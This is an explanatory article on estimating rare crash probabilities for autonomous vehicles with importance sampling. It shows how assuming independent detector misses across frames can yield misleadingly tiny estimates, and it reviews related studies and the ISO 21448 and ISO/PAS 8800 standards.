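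Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, combine such a model with importance sampling. They argue that a simulation does not need realistic pictures if the simulated detector is as accurate as the real one in the same situations. In their scenario, set in the CARLA simulator, a car follows another at 70 km/h, starting 15 m behind, until the one in front brakes abruptly. The following car brakes if its detector reports an obstacle within 10 m. Each run has 100 steps of 0.05 seconds, and a gap of less than 2 m counts as a crash. The method has four steps:

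1. Fit the error model. Innes and Ramamoorthy ran the detector YOLO-V3 on real photographs from KITTI, a public collection of traffic images, and recorded its results for 37,498 obstacles. A small neural network learned to predict the probability of detection from 14 scene variables, which describe the obstacle's type, position, rotation and how much of it is hidden. (The variables they list add up to 13.)
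2. Set up a proposal. This second network decides how often the simulated detector reports the car ahead during the tests. Its only input is the gap between the cars, and it starts as an imitation of the error model.
3. Adapt the proposal. In each of ten stages, the researchers simulated 100 runs, selected the few with the lowest robustness values and adjusted the proposal to make such runs more likely. This is a form of the cross-entropy method.
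4. Estimate the probability. They simulated 100 more runs with the final proposal and weighted the crashes.

The proposal is state-dependent, meaning that it sets the detection probability at each step based on the current gap. The weight of a run is therefore a product with one factor per step. Each factor is the probability of the detector's output under the error model divided by its probability under the proposal. If the probability of a miss is 1% under the error model and 50% under the proposal, each miss multiplies the weight by 0.02 and each detection by 1.98.

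The error model has a ROC-AUC of 0.777, so given one detected and one missed obstacle chosen at random, it assigns the detected one a higher probability of detection 77.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The collision estimate depends even more on calibration, which is how well the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies. If the detector misses 2% of obstacles where the model predicts 1%, 20 independent misses in a row are about a million times as likely as the model implies.

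Innes and Ramamoorthy assume good calibration but point out that KITTI's labels omit factors such as weather and reflections. The model also leaves out false alarms. Their detector was also trained on KITTI, so if the 37,498 obstacles come from the training images, it probably did better on them than it would on new ones.

### Precise and wrong

The table shows the results, averaged over ten repetitions. Under the naive proposal, the probability of detecting the car ahead is 50% at every step, regardless of the gap.

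| Method | Crashes | Estimated probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | 0 of 10,000 | 0 | None given |
| Naive proposal | 77 of 100 | 2.64 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 4.69 × 10⁻⁴⁹ |
| Naive proposal, more runs | 748 of 1,000 | 4.75 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2.16 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive proposal | 52 of 100 | 5.02 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.83 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Plain sampling was impractical because estimating a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ with a relative error of 10% would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ runs.

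With 100 runs, the naive and adaptive estimates differ by a factor of about 10³³, although the naive estimate looks more precise. Its standard error is 18% of the estimate, compared with 76% for the adaptive method.

A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two kinds of crash. The first has a probability of 10⁻⁹ on the road, and the proposal produces it in half of all runs. The second has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the proposal produces it in one run in 10,000. In 99% of cases, a batch of 100 runs contains only crashes of the first kind. The estimate is then about 10⁻⁹ with a standard error of 10%, although the true probability is 1,000 times as high. In the remaining 1%, a crash of the second kind appears with a much larger weight, and the estimate is at least 100 times too high. These rare overestimates bring the average over many batches up to the true probability.

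The naive proposal has the same problem. In a typical crash under the error model, the detector works almost perfectly until the cars are close and then misses many times in a row. A detector that misses half of all frames at any distance almost never produces this pattern, so nearly all of its crashes are of kinds that are far less likely under the error model. The standard error is calculated only from the weights that were sampled, so it does not account for larger weights that were missed. When Innes and Ramamoorthy increased the number of runs from 100 to 1,000, the naive estimate rose 18,000-fold, an increase of about 100,000 times its original standard error.

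The adaptive proposal produces crashes that are about 10⁶⁹ times as likely under the error model as those of the naive proposal with 100 runs. It keeps the detector's accuracy at 98% to 99.9% at safe distances and lowers it only as the gap becomes dangerous. These more plausible crashes make the adaptive estimate more credible but do not confirm it, because nobody can run enough plain simulations to find the true value.

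### Estimators since 2024

Delecki and colleagues tested a newer estimator on four simulated systems with failure probabilities between about 2 and 7 in 100,000. To be able to check the estimates, they measured each system's failure probability with ten million random runs. Each method then had 50,000 runs per trial.

One system is a pendulum that can fall left or right. A cross-entropy method, whose proposal did not depend on the pendulum's state, found falls in only one direction. Its estimates were 54% too low on average and varied by only about 5 percentage points between trials, so repeating the calculation would not have revealed the error. The new method uses a state-dependent proposal and found falls in both directions, with an average error of −4%. In a second system, a car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing misjudges the pedestrian's position and speed. The average error there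 was −22% for the cross-entropy method and −2% for the new method.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator that guarantees a margin of error at a stated confidence level after a limited number of runs. Such guarantees can reveal that an estimate is less precise than it appears. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for deriving them, uses the largest possible weight rather than the largest observed. In the example with two kinds of crash, that weight is 0.01, so after 100 runs the inequality would guarantee with 95% confidence only that the probability is below about 0.0012. This is a much weaker claim than 10⁻⁹ give or take 10%.

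*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies these samplers to commercial software. It tests an autonomous truck in a scenario where another vehicle cuts in and noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Two adaptive methods found failures where plain random sampling found none. The paper then looks for patterns in the noise that caused the failures.

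### Twenty misses in a row

Better sampling makes the estimate of collision probability under the error model more accurate, but that model may not describe the detector accurately. If a driver faced the CARLA scenario once a minute, an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ would mean one crash in about three trillion hours, which is over 30 million times as safe as the human benchmark of 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour.

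The number is so small because the method multiplies a separate probability for every frame. In an example from Innes and Ramamoorthy, a detector with 99% accuracy causes a crash only if it misses an obstacle for one second, at 20 frames a second. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing all 20 frames is 0.01 to the power 20, or 10⁻⁴⁰. The table compares this with other assumptions, all for a detector that misses 1% of frames.

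| Assumption about misses | Probability of missing 20 given frames in a row |
|---|---|
| Independent in every frame | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| Each miss has a 50% chance of being followed by another | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another | 0.0014 |
| One obstacle in a million stays invisible throughout, other misses are independent | 10⁻⁶ |
| One obstacle in 1,000 stays invisible throughout, other misses are independent | 0.001 |

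In the last row, the result comes almost entirely from the invisible obstacles rather than from independent misses. Improving the detector's accuracy on all the other obstacles from 99% to 99.9% would therefore barely change it.

Persistence also reduces the benefit of a controller that tolerates more misses in a row. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses the braking example from *The missing link*, in which 14 misses in a row lead to a crash. If misses are independent, raising that number to 20 makes a crash a trillion times less likely. If each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the same change only reduces the probability of a crash from 0.25% to 0.14%.

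The error model captures some of the persistence of misses across frames. A car that stays half hidden has a lower detection probability in every frame, because occlusion is one of the scene variables. But colour isn't one of them, so if the detector can't recognise cars of an unusual colour, the model spreads those misses over cars of all colours and treats them as independent. It can't learn that the same car would also be missed in the next frame, because it is trained on separate obstacles in single photographs.

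The safety case in *The missing link* also offers a way to handle such conditions. It separates how often a condition that affects perception occurs from how often the detector fails under it. An engineer can then multiply the two for each condition and add up the results. A rare colour that always makes the detector fail would add its full frequency to the total, but only if someone had thought to list it.

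### How long real misses last

Many misses are brief. *Failing to Learn* (2017) reports that detectors often find an object in one frame and miss it in the next, even when little has moved, and uses this inconsistency to spot errors. Detectors have become more accurate since then, but brief misses still occur.

Other misses last long enough to matter. Oboril and colleagues ran a lidar-based detector on 25,200 frames of recorded driving, about 1.4 hours, and looked for misses that could lead to a severe collision. They found three, which lasted 17 frames in total, or an average of 1.1 seconds each at five frames a second. Only 0.07% of all frames contained such a miss, but 14 of the 17 missed frames directly followed another missed frame, which would be extremely unlikely if the misses were independent. Three events are too few for a reliable average, and a camera-based detector may behave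 differently.

Oboril and colleagues counted every frame with a severe miss as a possible collision and assumed that the car ahead was standing still, which is nearly the opposite of what Innes and Ramamoorthy assumed. Using data on how often cars are in dangerous situations, they estimated one severe collision every 0.4 hours. The two results are not directly comparable because the detectors and scenarios differ. Neither calculation measures how long misses last. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their model counts one miss of 500 frames the same as 100 misses of five frames, although the consequences differ.

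Popov and colleagues instead ask how often a car overlooks a hazard and for how long. The rates they use imply that an overlooked hazard stays overlooked for 0.8 to 2.9 seconds on average, depending on speed and on whether the car is at an intersection. If these durations follow an exponential distribution, between 29% and 71% of them exceed one second. Even with a 1 in 1,000 chance of overlooking a hazard, which they consider very optimistic, the chance of overlooking one for more than a second would be roughly 3 to 7 in 10,000, far above 10⁻⁴⁰.

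Simulations confirm that the length of gaps in detection matters. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) made the driving software Apollo follow another car while they switched detection on and off at random. They controlled the share of time with detection and the average length of the gaps. Once the other car was detected about 75% of the time, more detection no longer reduced collisions. The length of the gaps had a much stronger effect, and Apollo could avoid a collision even with a low share of detection if the gaps were short. When a pedestrian was crossing the road, however, frequent short gaps were dangerous because the software could not estimate the pedestrian's speed.

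Detection gaps of well under a second can be enough to cause a collision. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated motorway driving in which the perception system lost the car ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. When the car reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object, and braking started 0.6 seconds late on average.

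Several detectors can also fail on the same scene, as in Vassilev and colleagues' 25 mph stop-sign run. Multiplying the five detectors' separate miss rates would have made such a joint failure seem almost impossible.

An estimate of persistent misses therefore has to count encounters, not frames. A three-second approach filmed at 30 frames a second gives 90 frames but only one independent test. If a detector finds the obstacle in time in all of 3,000 randomly chosen encounters with different obstacles, the probability of a persistent miss is below 0.001 with 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the probability is below 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ would take 600 trillion such encounters.

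### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise from the limits of a system even when no part is broken, such as a detector missing a car. Manufacturers who follow it analyse which combinations of driving scenario, car behaviour and behaviour of other road users would lead to harm. Popov and colleagues describe this standard and related ones as "guardrails" that leave open how to prove a vehicle safe enough for public roads.

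ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), it describes AI system properties that manufacturers can use to argue convincingly that there is no "unreasonable risk". The contents list of ISO's final draft has separate headings for categories of evidence, the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and virtual versus physical testing. A calculated collision probability could therefore be one piece of evidence in a larger argument.

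An estimated collision probability should be reported with its uncertainty. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that estimating the failure rate of a reliable component takes a large amount of data, and that engineers have to quantify the remaining uncertainty when data are limited. For the CARLA estimate, this uncertainty would include the chance that some obstacles stay invisible, which the published standard error does not include.

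ISO/PAS 8800 may itself change. The Serbian standards institute's catalogue shows that ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.
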